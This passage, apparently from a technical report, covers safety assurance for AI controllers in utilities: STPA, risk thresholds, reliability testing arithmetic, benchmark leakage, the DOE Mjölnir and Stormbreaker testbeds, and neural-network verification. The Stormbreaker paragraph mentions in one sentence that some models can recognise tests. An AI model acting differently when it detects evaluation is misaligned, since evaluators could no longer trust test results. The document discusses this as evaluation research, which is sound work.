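System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from the system-safety ideas in the previous section. Analysts using older methods divide a system into parts and examine how each might fail. With STPA, they also look for accidents that can happen when every part works as specified.

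The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that needed its engines to slow its descent. When its legs unfolded, the vibration produced false touchdown signals. The software responded as specified and shut the engines down 40 metres above the ground. In Thomas's (2024) terms, incorrect feedback made the controller's internal model of the process wrong, so it issued a command that would have been correct on the ground.

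The first of the four steps is to name the losses that the analysis should prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For a chemical reactor, Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, lists deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss, and then two hazards: a release of the toxic chemical, and an inability to make the product. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a hazard as a state that designers can eliminate or control. A storm is therefore not a hazard for the utility, but underdosed water is. With invented limits, the analysis might begin like this:

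- Losses: customers fall ill or suffer injury (L1); the utility cannot supply usable water (L2).
- Hazards: water leaves the plant with a residual below 0.8 milligrams per litre (H1) or above 2.0 (H2).

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the second phase, managers set the policy, operators supervise the learned controller, the learned controller sends a dose setting to the local pump controller, and the pump adds chlorine. Readings from the river and the outlet go back to the learned controller. Results of chlorine tests at customers' taps go to the managers, perhaps weekly, but not to the learned controller.

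In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. They use the four kinds of wrong action from the previous section, which are called "unsafe control actions" in STPA. The table applies them to one command, a change of dose.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the chlorine controller | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | It leaves the dose at 2 when a storm raises the demand from 1.2 to 1.9 | H1 |
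| It gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | It raises the dose to 4 while the river is clear | H2 |
| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It raises the dose an hour after the muddy water arrives | H1 |
| It stops too soon or continues for too long | It keeps the dose at 4 after the river has cleared | H2 |

The fourth step is to build causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe command might have no effect. The controller might leave the dose at 2 because the cloudiness sensor has jammed at yesterday's value, or because the controller was trained on too few storms. It might raise the dose correctly, but the chlorine tank is empty. It might hold the dose at 4 because someone has let the outlet sensor drift and it now reads low.

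This last step depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Leveson and Thomas, who invented STPA, report that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the same scenarios and many more, with less time and money. Their introduction gives no figures for these comparisons. Even if the claim is right, finding more scenarios than another method does not show that the list is complete.

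For the utility, the benefit is that each scenario can become a requirement that someone can check. Three follow from the analysis above, with invented figures:

1. When the chlorine demand rises by up to 0.7 milligrams per litre within an hour, inside the operating domain, the residual at the outlet stays between 0.8 and 2.0. Engineers can test this by connecting the controller to a simulated plant and replaying storms.
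2. When two separate cloudiness sensors disagree by more than 20 per cent, the controller marks its dose as invalid and alerts an operator within one minute. Engineers can test this by feeding it mismatched readings. (The utility has to buy a second sensor.)
3. When the residual stays above 2.0 for five minutes, a limiter that shares no software or sensors with the controller returns the pump to a dose set by the operator. Engineers can test this by commanding an excessive dose in a plant that is not supplying customers.

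### From acceptable risk to failure rates

No equipment meets such requirements every time, so someone has to decide how often it may fail. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which nobody may use the system. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the modern approach to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr separated the scientific task of estimating a risk from the public task of deciding whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year (100 per million people), which is comparable to the risks of ordinary life. His proposed design target was far lower, at 10⁻⁸, or about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote equates this with 0.1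 deaths per million, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million.)

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar approach in its 1986 safety goals. Under these goals, the possibility of an accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden death that someone living nearby faces from all other accidents.

These figures limit individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a year. Regulators also consider societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people. Suppose each customer exposed to a gross chlorine overdose has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and the invented utility accepts an individual risk of 10⁻⁷ a year. The overdose may then happen no more than once in 1,000 years (10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ a year). This limit is the same for 1,000 customers as for 100,000, but in the larger town one overdose would kill about ten people, and the public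 might well demand a stricter limit.

IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, applies limits on acceptable risk to equipment through four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). For protection that acts only when something goes wrong, each level limits the chance that it fails when needed. For equipment that works continuously, each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

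| Level | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in | On demand: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 0.001% to 0.01% |

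If the learned controller ran the pump without a limiter, it would have to meet the limit of one gross overdose in 1,000 years by itself. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, near the strict end of SIL 2, and no vendor could run the controller for long enough to show it (the next section gives the hours). With a limiter, the controller could fail far more often. If it would cause a gross overdose once in five years, the limiter may fail no more than once in every 200 times it is needed, which is also SIL 2 but far easier to show for a simple device. This calculation holds only if the controller and limiter fail independently. If both relied on the same sensor, a coating of mud on it could make both fail at once.

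A system that meets a risk target on paper can still miss it in service. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

The targets are harder to apply to software. A relay wears out at a rate engineers can measure, whereas a software fault is a design error that can reappear whenever the same conditions do. Standards therefore require stricter development methods at higher levels instead of a measured failure rate. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods, such as formal proof and code analysis, do not carry over to learned models. This is a strong reason to use a conventional limiter to meet the safety target wherever one is adequate.

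### Safety terms without thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use safety engineering terms without the thresholds that give them meaning. Engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets a limit society has already set. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers instead to "a robustness target set based on a safety case", so the safety case is used to choose the target. Other developers and researchers have proposed showing that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how many deaths would count as one or what likelihood is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West think that companies are in effect deciding how many deaths are acceptable, and that they justify lower standards by citing an arms race with China. They write mainly about military systems but expect weak military standards to spread to civilian infrastructure.

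They are right that the passages they quote, which date from 2023 to 2025, lack numbers. This matters to a water utility because nobody can derive a failure rate for a pump from "no catastrophe". A developer could reply that it has no accident record from which to estimate such rates. Khlaaf concedes much of this in a 2023 paper, which calls the probability of AI failures an open problem and leaves the estimation of likelihoods out of its scope. But people can set a limit before anyone knows how to show that a product meets it, and a product that cannot be shown to meet the limit is not used in the plant.

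They are less convincing when they say that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation, while engineers only measured risk. Starr recommended the nuclear limits they cite, and he had worked to commercialise the technology. Experts with an interest in the outcome therefore helped to set the thresholds then too, although a public regulator made the final decision.

### Should the bar be the system it replaces?

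Many people would judge a new system by its benefits, or by whether it does better than the person or machine it replaces. Wiesbrock, for example, says that AI will always make some mistakes, and that its usefulness lies in being "statistically better than alternative solutions". If an automated car crashes a little less often than human drivers, keeping it off the road until it is nearly perfect leads to more deaths. Traditional safety engineers also weigh benefits. They aim to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means considering what further protection would cost. Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept more risk from activities that bring them greater benefits.

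Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the threshold for acceptable risk. They argue that safety is about the harm a system does when it fails, and that AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

Suppose the utility's operators let the residual fall below 0.8 for 12 hours a year, in short lapses on calm nights, while the learned controller does so for only 6 hours, all during one storm. If the river carries ten times as many microbes during the storm, the controller's 6 hours expose customers to as much danger as 60 calm hours, five times the operators' total, even though it spent half as long below 0.8. The comparison would have to cover the same conditions and measure harm instead of hours.

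A fixed threshold can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the controller's 6 hours came in short lapses on calm nights, as the operators' did, and the limit was 3 hours a year. Neither would meet the limit, but if the utility applied it only to the controller, it would reject the controller and leave its customers with twice the exposure. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore go too far in excluding human performance altogether, because the operators' record is the best evidence of the risk customers would face without the controller.

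The utility has good reason to use both tests. It can set a fixed ceiling on the risk of gross overdoses and of underdosing during storms, regardless of the operators' record, and then choose the least harmful option below that ceiling. The options should include the present staff and a conventional controller with a second sensor. The ceiling should probably be strict, because few customers can choose who supplies their tap water, and Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them.

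## What can testing before release show?

Once the invented utility has written down an operating domain, requirements and a ceiling on risk, it can test the chlorine controller against them. Tests before release are good at exposing frequent errors but give much weaker evidence that rare errors are absent. This matters here because the utility's ceiling allows a gross overdose only once in 1,000 years.

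### From old records to the live plant

Engineers usually test in stages, adding more of the real plant each time. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest starting with crude tests because engineers can repeat them quickly while the system is still changing. The table shows a typical sequence for the controller.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical data | The controller calculates doses for past days that were not in its training data | Large errors in ordinary conditions | How the plant would have responded to the controller's own doses |
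| Simulation or digital twin | The controller doses a computer model of the plant | Behaviour over hours or days, including storms worse than any on record | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | The real pump controller runs against the simulated plant | Late messages, lost connections, incompatible settings | Faults in the real pump, pipes and sensors |
| Shadow operation | The controller reads the live sensors, but operators still set the dose | Dirty sensors, and how often the river leaves the operating domain | The effects of the controller's doses |
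| Limited live use | The controller sets the dose within narrow limits while staff watch | How the real plant responds to the controller | Rare events, and what happens once staff stop watching closely |

Old records take little effort to use, but they contain only what happened at the doses the operators chose. Suppose the operators dosed 2.0 milligrams per litre one day and measured a residual of 0.8. If the controller would have chosen 1.9, the testers can work out that the residual would have been 0.7, which is below the limit. They can't take the calculation much further, because the residual is one of the controller's inputs. A lower dose would have changed its next reading and then its next dose, and the records contain neither.

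A simulator solves that problem by calculating how the plant responds to each dose. Engineers call it a digital twin when they use data from one plant to keep it matched to that plant. Either way, the test is only as accurate as the simulator. The utility can check the simulator against data from storms that its builders did not use. Suppose its predictions of the residual are wrong by up to 0.15 in those storms, and the lowest residual in the controller's simulated tests is 0.85. The controller stayed above 0.8 in simulation, but the real residual could have been as low as 0.70. To show that the real residual would stay above 0.8, the utility would need a simulated minimum above 0.95 or a more accurate simulator.

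Even that check covers only doses that operators have tried, but a learned controller may choose others. The vendor may also fit the simulator to the same records as the controller. If those records contain no cold, muddy days, both may be wrong about such days in the same way, and the test will not reveal the error.

Shadow operation tests the controller on the real river instead of a simulated one, but it can hide bad tuning. Suppose the controller reacts too strongly to changes in the residual. While the operators set the dose, they keep the residual steady, so the controller's recommendations vary little. Once the controller takes over, it raises the dose too far and then, when the delayed reading arrives from the outlet, cuts it too far. The residual swings up and down although nothing unusual has happened in the river.

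Limited live use would expose the swings if the limits are wide enough. Keeping the controller within 0.3 milligrams per litre of the operators' dose protects customers during the trial, but it also prevents the controller from responding when a storm raises demand by 0.7. The trial would then provide almost no evidence of how the controller performs in storms.

### How many failure-free hours are enough?

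Suppose the controller gets through all these stages and runs for n hours without a gross overdose. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero, because it may have been lucky. If failures happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Statisticians commonly take as an upper bound the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

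e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 3 divided by the number of hours it ran. (For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.) After 1,000 failure-free hours, or about six weeks, the bound is one failure in 333 hours. To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, the vendor needs about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years for one unit. If the system fails once during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the total rises to 54 years. If the vendor retrains the model to fix the failure, the count strictly starts again from zero.

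Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong for each input, but the inputs arrive at random. If each input has a chance p of triggering a failure and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is very close to 1 − e^(−Ktp), the same formula as above with λ = Kp. The reasoning also applies to a learned controller as long as nobody changes the model.

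To show that the controller alone would cause less than one gross overdose in 1,000 years, the invented utility would need 3,000 years of testing without a failure, or about 26 million hours. The limiter from the previous section makes this easier. If the controller is allowed to cause an overdose once in five years and the limiter is allowed to fail once in 200 times, the controller needs 15 years without an overdose and the limiter needs about 600 tests without a failure. At ten tests a day, a technician could finish the limiter tests in two months. The tests have to vary as real overdoses would, because 600 repeats of the same test would mostly show that the limiter works in that one case.

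Fifteen years is still too long for one plant, so the utility could rely more on the limiter. After one clean year, the bound on the controller is three overdoses a year. The limiter must then fail no more than once in 3,000 times, and showing this takes about 9,000 clean tests, which would be tedious by hand but feasible on an automated bench. Combining two 95 per cent bounds leaves at least 90 per cent confidence in the result, provided that the controller and limiter fail independently. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A simple limiter is a good candidate for such measurement. Ashmore also argues that engineers may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

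### The classic results

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test flight software against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit that just met the target would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

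In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether finding and fixing faults would get engineers to that level of dependability sooner. They looked at test data from a military-style command and control system. The program ran for an average of 289 units of time between failures after 40 failures and fixes, and 1,054 after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. This is because the faults that often cause failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

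Littlewood and Strigini also defend the extreme targets. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems. A regulator therefore cannot solve the problem just by relaxing the target. They concluded that no method existed for validating such reliability in systems that depend on complex software.

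Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A large commercial fleet could cover it faster, but its cars would already be on public roads.

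### Ways round the limit

The most obvious way to shorten a trial is to run many units in parallel. If 100 water utilities run the same controller, each needs only 3,000 hours, or 125 days, to reach a total of 300,000. This assumes that an hour at one plant is as informative as an hour at another. A trial that runs from May to early September provides no data on late autumn or winter, however many plants take part. If all the plants draw on one river, a single storm affects them all and provides much less evidence than 100 separate storms. The hours can also be combined only if the controllers are identical, which they won't be if the vendor retrains the model for each river.

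A simulator can run faster than real time, and this saves the most time for systems that make decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test took a tenth of a second. At that rate, testing to their target would take over 1.1 million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, 32 years for one that decides once an hour, and 16 months for one that decides once a day. They saw little benefit for flight software, which decides many times a second, and pointed out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct.

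Chlorine dosing is slow, so it is better suited to this approach. If the controller revises the dose every five minutes, 26 million hours contain about 315 million decisions. A computer that takes a thousandth of a second per decision can run them all in under four days. But the utility has to supply 3,000 years of realistic river conditions, and it may have only ten years of records.

Testers can save more time by simulating mostly dangerous conditions and then correcting for how rarely they occur. Suppose a kind of flood comes once in 50 years. The testers simulate 10,000 such floods, and the controller grossly overdoses in ten of them, or 1 in 1,000. The estimated rate of gross overdoses from this cause is 1/50 × 1/1,000 a year, or once in 50,000 years. This estimate depends on knowing how often such floods come and on the simulator being accurate in conditions that have rarely been measured.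 The estimated total rate of overdoses also leaves out any cause that nobody simulates, however common, such as an outlet sensor that slowly starts to read low.

In a Bayesian argument, experts estimate how likely different failure rates are from the design and the vendor's record, then update those estimates as the trial runs without failures. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that the controller would cause an average of one gross overdose in 1,000 years, and think that otherwise it would cause one every two years. Ten utilities run it for a year each and see none. If the controller caused an overdose every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in those ten years of operation would be only 0.7 per cent (e⁻⁵). The probability that it has this higher failure rate therefore falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

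The ten-year trial seems as informative as 3,000 years of testing because the experts had already ruled out every failure rate between those they assumed for a good and a bad controller. Suppose a bad controller would instead fail once in 100 years. It would get through the trial about 90 per cent of the time, so a pass would lower the probability that the controller is bad only from 10 per cent to about 9. The trial can hardly distinguish one failure in 100 years from one in 1,000.

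This makes the quality of the experts' judgement crucial. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think that such judgement will inevitably remain important, because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge. Small doubts can have a large effect. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that the limiter fails no more than once in 100,000 times, but has no idea how often it fails if that belief is wrong. If it is wrong, the limiter could in the worst case fail every time, so a cautious assessor has to allow for a failure probability of about 1 per cent, nearly all of it due to the expert's doubt.

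### Why good scores may not transfer

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use, but published scores for AI in power and water systems often come from tests that don't.

*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) re-tested models that detect cyberattacks on a power grid. It used a public dataset of 78,368 readings from a laboratory grid, stored in 15 files. Its main score, macro-F1, combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of events that the detector catches, and gives equal weight to attacks and natural events. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.50 on this task.

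The five earlier studies that Islam and Shihavuddin checked had used readings from every file for both training and testing, and reported scores of 0.89 to 0.94 on various measures. Islam and Shihavuddin's best model scored 0.905 when they mixed the readings in a similar way, but 0.594 when they kept whole files out of training.

The cause was leakage, meaning that information from the test data got into the training data. Neighbouring readings in a file are almost identical, so when the researchers split the readings at random between the training and test sets, 45.8 per cent of the test readings had a near-copy in the training set. When they held out whole files, only 5 per cent did. On unfamiliar files, the detector labelled most natural events as attacks, and retuning it improved its score by less than 0.01. Islam and Shihavuddin estimate that, for predicting results on a new file, the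 dataset's 78,368 examples are worth only 15 independent ones. The utilities that share one river are not independent examples either.

This is a recent preprint, but *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026) found similar difficulties with the same laboratory data. It held out whole files and tested models on distinguishing five kinds of event instead of two, and no model scored above 0.45. The size of the drop depends on the data, though. On two simulated grids without near-copies, scores fell by only 0.009 and 0.026 when Islam and Shihavuddin held out whole days.

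Even when training and test data are carefully split, a test can overestimate how well a system will perform on later data. The detector in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) scored 0.96 when the researchers shuffled the data and 0.93 when they kept blocks of time together. It scored 0.80 when they trained it on the first three quarters of the record and tested it on the last quarter. They attribute most of the drop to change over time, or drift, which a later section covers.

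Water treatment data can change just as much. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested five anomaly detectors on data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research. They set each detector's alarm threshold so that only 1 per cent of the normal training readings exceeded it. In the later test data, 78 to 80 per cent of the normal readings exceeded the threshold for four of the detectors, and 1.3 per cent did for the fifth. An operator who relied on any of those four thresholds would see alarms for most of a normal day. Shi and colleagues calculated their own alarm score from each detector's errors, so the detectors' built-in alarms might do better.

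Test data can also leave out events that will occur when the detector is in use. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on data from a laboratory gas pipeline, leaving out one category of attack at a time. One model detected 97.8 per cent of attacks that send false settings to the equipment when its training data included that category, but only 2.2 per cent when it was left out. The model still detected nearly all the attacks in another category that was left out, so the drop depends on how much a new attack resembles those in the training data.

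*Sherlock* (2025) introduces a simulated power-grid dataset and tests four existing detectors on 18 attacks. Two detectors caught none, one caught 7, and one caught 16 but also raised 33 false alarms. The tests excluded readings affected by maintenance and switching, which happen all the time on a real grid.

Even with suitable data, a flattering metric can hide errors. One model in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) scored 0.99999 on AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen faulty moment as more suspicious than a healthy one. Yet it missed 2.11 per cent of the short windows of data at the start of a fault. Most of those misses were probably brief delays, since it missed only 0.007 per cent of windows once the fault had developed. It also gave a false trip signal in 0.079 per cent of the healthy windows. With a new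 window every 2.5 milliseconds, a relay on a healthy line would receive a false signal about every three seconds at that rate. (The rate on a quiet line may be far lower, because the test windows came from recordings with faults in them.)

Hospitals had a similar experience with a widely used sepsis model, which a later section describes. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking how the vendor split the data, what it filtered out, and how many false alarms to expect per day. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for learned grid protection, includes tests on the same grid under shifted conditions and on grids the model has not seen. The water utility could ask for results from another river and from a storm season later than any in the training data.

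### The Mjölnir testbed

In April 2026, the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities, vendors and researchers can upload a model and test it against various attacks. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to leak sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. Users can run the same tests on several models to see which is the most robust and by how much.

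The announcement describes tests of the uploaded model but does not mention the user's sensors, protective devices or staff. It also sets no pass mark, so the most robust of three models may still be unsafe. A user cannot put the results into the 3/n formula, because attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, and the share of attacks that succeed is therefore different from the failure rate in ordinary service. A power company could use Mjölnir to find out which of three forecasting models is hardest to manipulate, but it would have to test separately whether that model is accurate on its own grid during a heatwave.

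The department extended the testbed to language models and agents in July 2026 with a system called Stormbreaker. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that a fixed set of test questions can fail to measure how a system will perform in a changing workplace, where its instructions, tools and surroundings all matter. (Some general-purpose models can also recognise tests, as a later section discusses.) Stormbreaker's users can change the instructions, tools or surroundings one at a time, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. The water utility's testers could similarly make the river in their own simulator cloudier until the residual fell below 0.8, and then check how far that point lies beyond the 50 units that the operating domain allows.

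## What can mathematical proof and runtime limits guarantee?

No matter how many storms the invented utility simulates, it tests only some of the readings that the chlorine controller could receive. A mathematical proof can cover every reading in a stated set, including untested ones. A runtime safeguard is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks or overrides an AI component while it operates. It is meant to stop the component's mistakes before they reach the pump. Both can give firmer guarantees than testing, but only under assumptions about the plant that someone has to check.

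### The verification problem

Suppose the chlorine controller is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings (parameters) come from training. To verify it, engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, then use a tool to check whether the network's output f(x) lies in S for every x in X. The tool either proves that it does, finds a counterexample (an input that leads to an unacceptable output), or runs out of time.

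For example, the utility's engineers might estimate that river water with a cloudiness of 40 to 50 units has a chlorine demand of at most 1.9 milligrams per litre, so a dose of 2.7 would leave a residual of at least 0.8. X then contains every reading in which cloudiness is in that range and the other five inputs are anywhere in the operating domain, and S contains every dose of 2.7 or more. A proof would rule out a smaller dose for any of those readings.

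### Bounding and splitting

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the tools work. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum is 1, because y equals 1 − x up to x = 0.5 and x after that. Nobody can write out a network with thousands of neurons in this way, so tools calculate bounds instead.

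The simplest method, interval arithmetic, follows the range of each quantity through the network:

1. 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. 1 − x lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second neuron's output.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. Interval arithmetic adds the two neurons' maxima, even though the first neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0.

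Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x from 0.5 to 1, the first outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. The two halves cover every input, which completes the proof. To prove that y stays below 1.2, a tool would need two more splits within the upper half.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) never rises above the line x, and ReLU(1 − x) is exactly 1 − x. Adding them gives y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the true maximum, without splitting. The most successful tools calculate linear bounds like these. In deeper networks, the small gaps between the lines and the real curves add up, so these tools still need to split.

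Splitting can make verification take a huge amount of computation. Halving each of the chlorine controller's six inputs once produces 64 boxes, and doing so four times produces about 17 million. Splitting every input is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels, so tools often split on neurons instead, treating separately the cases where a neuron's input is positive and where it is negative. (The split at 0.5 was of this kind, since 2x − 1 changes sign there.) A network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. One good bound often settles a huge group of cases at once, but engineers can't easily tell in advance whether a proof will take a second or a month.

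### What the tools can prove

An early benchmark for verifying neural networks was a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first attempts to check ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case.

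The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on some of the competition's benchmarks.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a small drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Calculate power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classify images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
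| Recognise traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify images with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every case for the largest network, VGG-16, but left 77 unsolved for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. The range of inputs also matters greatly, and some of the VGG-16 cases let only a single pixel vary. A case counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample, and every traffic-sign case it solved ended in a counterexample.

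Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 per cent. Nearly a third of these came from sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without them the share is 91 per cent. The share also depends on which cases people submit. One contributor deliberately included image-classification cases that the same tool had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the tool solved only 38 of that benchmark's 60. The selection also changes from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 main benchmarks, against 24 in 2026. The 94 per cent is therefore not the chance that a tool could answer a water utility's question. The ACAS Xu result is encouraging, and is a better guide for a dosing model with six inputs.

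A utility would also need some expertise. A deliberately simple entry, built partly to show what non-specialists could achieve, solved 46 per cent of the cases.

The tools can be wrong. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers accepted ACT's answers because nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose faulty tools. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The winner received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it. Until then, the utility would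 be wise to run two unrelated tools.

Rounding is a smaller problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property that barely holds in the proof can fail slightly in use. The utility could allow for this by proving a minimum dose of 2.71 instead of 2.70.

Long trials have to start again whenever the vendor retrains the model, but a tool may be able to repeat the proof in minutes.

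### Worst cases in power-flow networks

Grid operators use a calculation called optimal power flow to find the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages and power lines within their limits. Neural networks can approximate the answer much faster, but the generator settings they produce may break a limit. Engineers want to know whether a violation is possible and how large the worst one could be.

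*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) calculated the largest possible violation for a simplified version of the problem, on grids with up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). It turned each neural network into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, then searched the whole input range. The largest violation was up to ten times as large as the worst one in the data. Ordinary testing finds only the worst violation among the cases tried, so it can make a neural network look much safer than it is.

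The worst cases were at the edges of the networks' training range, and widening that range reduced them. The chlorine vendor could do the same by training on cloudiness of up to 70 units for an operating domain that ends at 50, if it has realistic data for water that cloudy.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, work with the full, nonlinear equations. During training, they calculate bounds on the worst violations and penalise the neural network for them. They report substantially smaller worst-case violations on grids of 57 to 793 buses, and say they are the first to verify all the operating limits for neural networks of this kind on large grids. Here, "verify" can mean guaranteeing that a violation stays below a certain size, rather than that none occurs.

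They also had to choose what the network predicts. In one design, it predicts generator settings, and a conventional program then works out the voltages by repeating its calculation until the answer settles. The usual bounding methods do not work on this repeated calculation. In the other design, the network predicts every voltage directly, so engineers can bound the results, but the predicted voltages may not match the actual demand for power exactly. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 per cent across the system.

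### From the network to the plant

A proof about the chlorine controller's dose does not guarantee that enough chlorine remains in the water. If ammonia raises the demand to 2.4, a dose of 2.7 leaves only 0.3, even though the proof is still valid. If mud on the sensor makes a cloudiness of 45 look like 10, the reading falls outside X and the proof does not apply. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that proofs about a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system.

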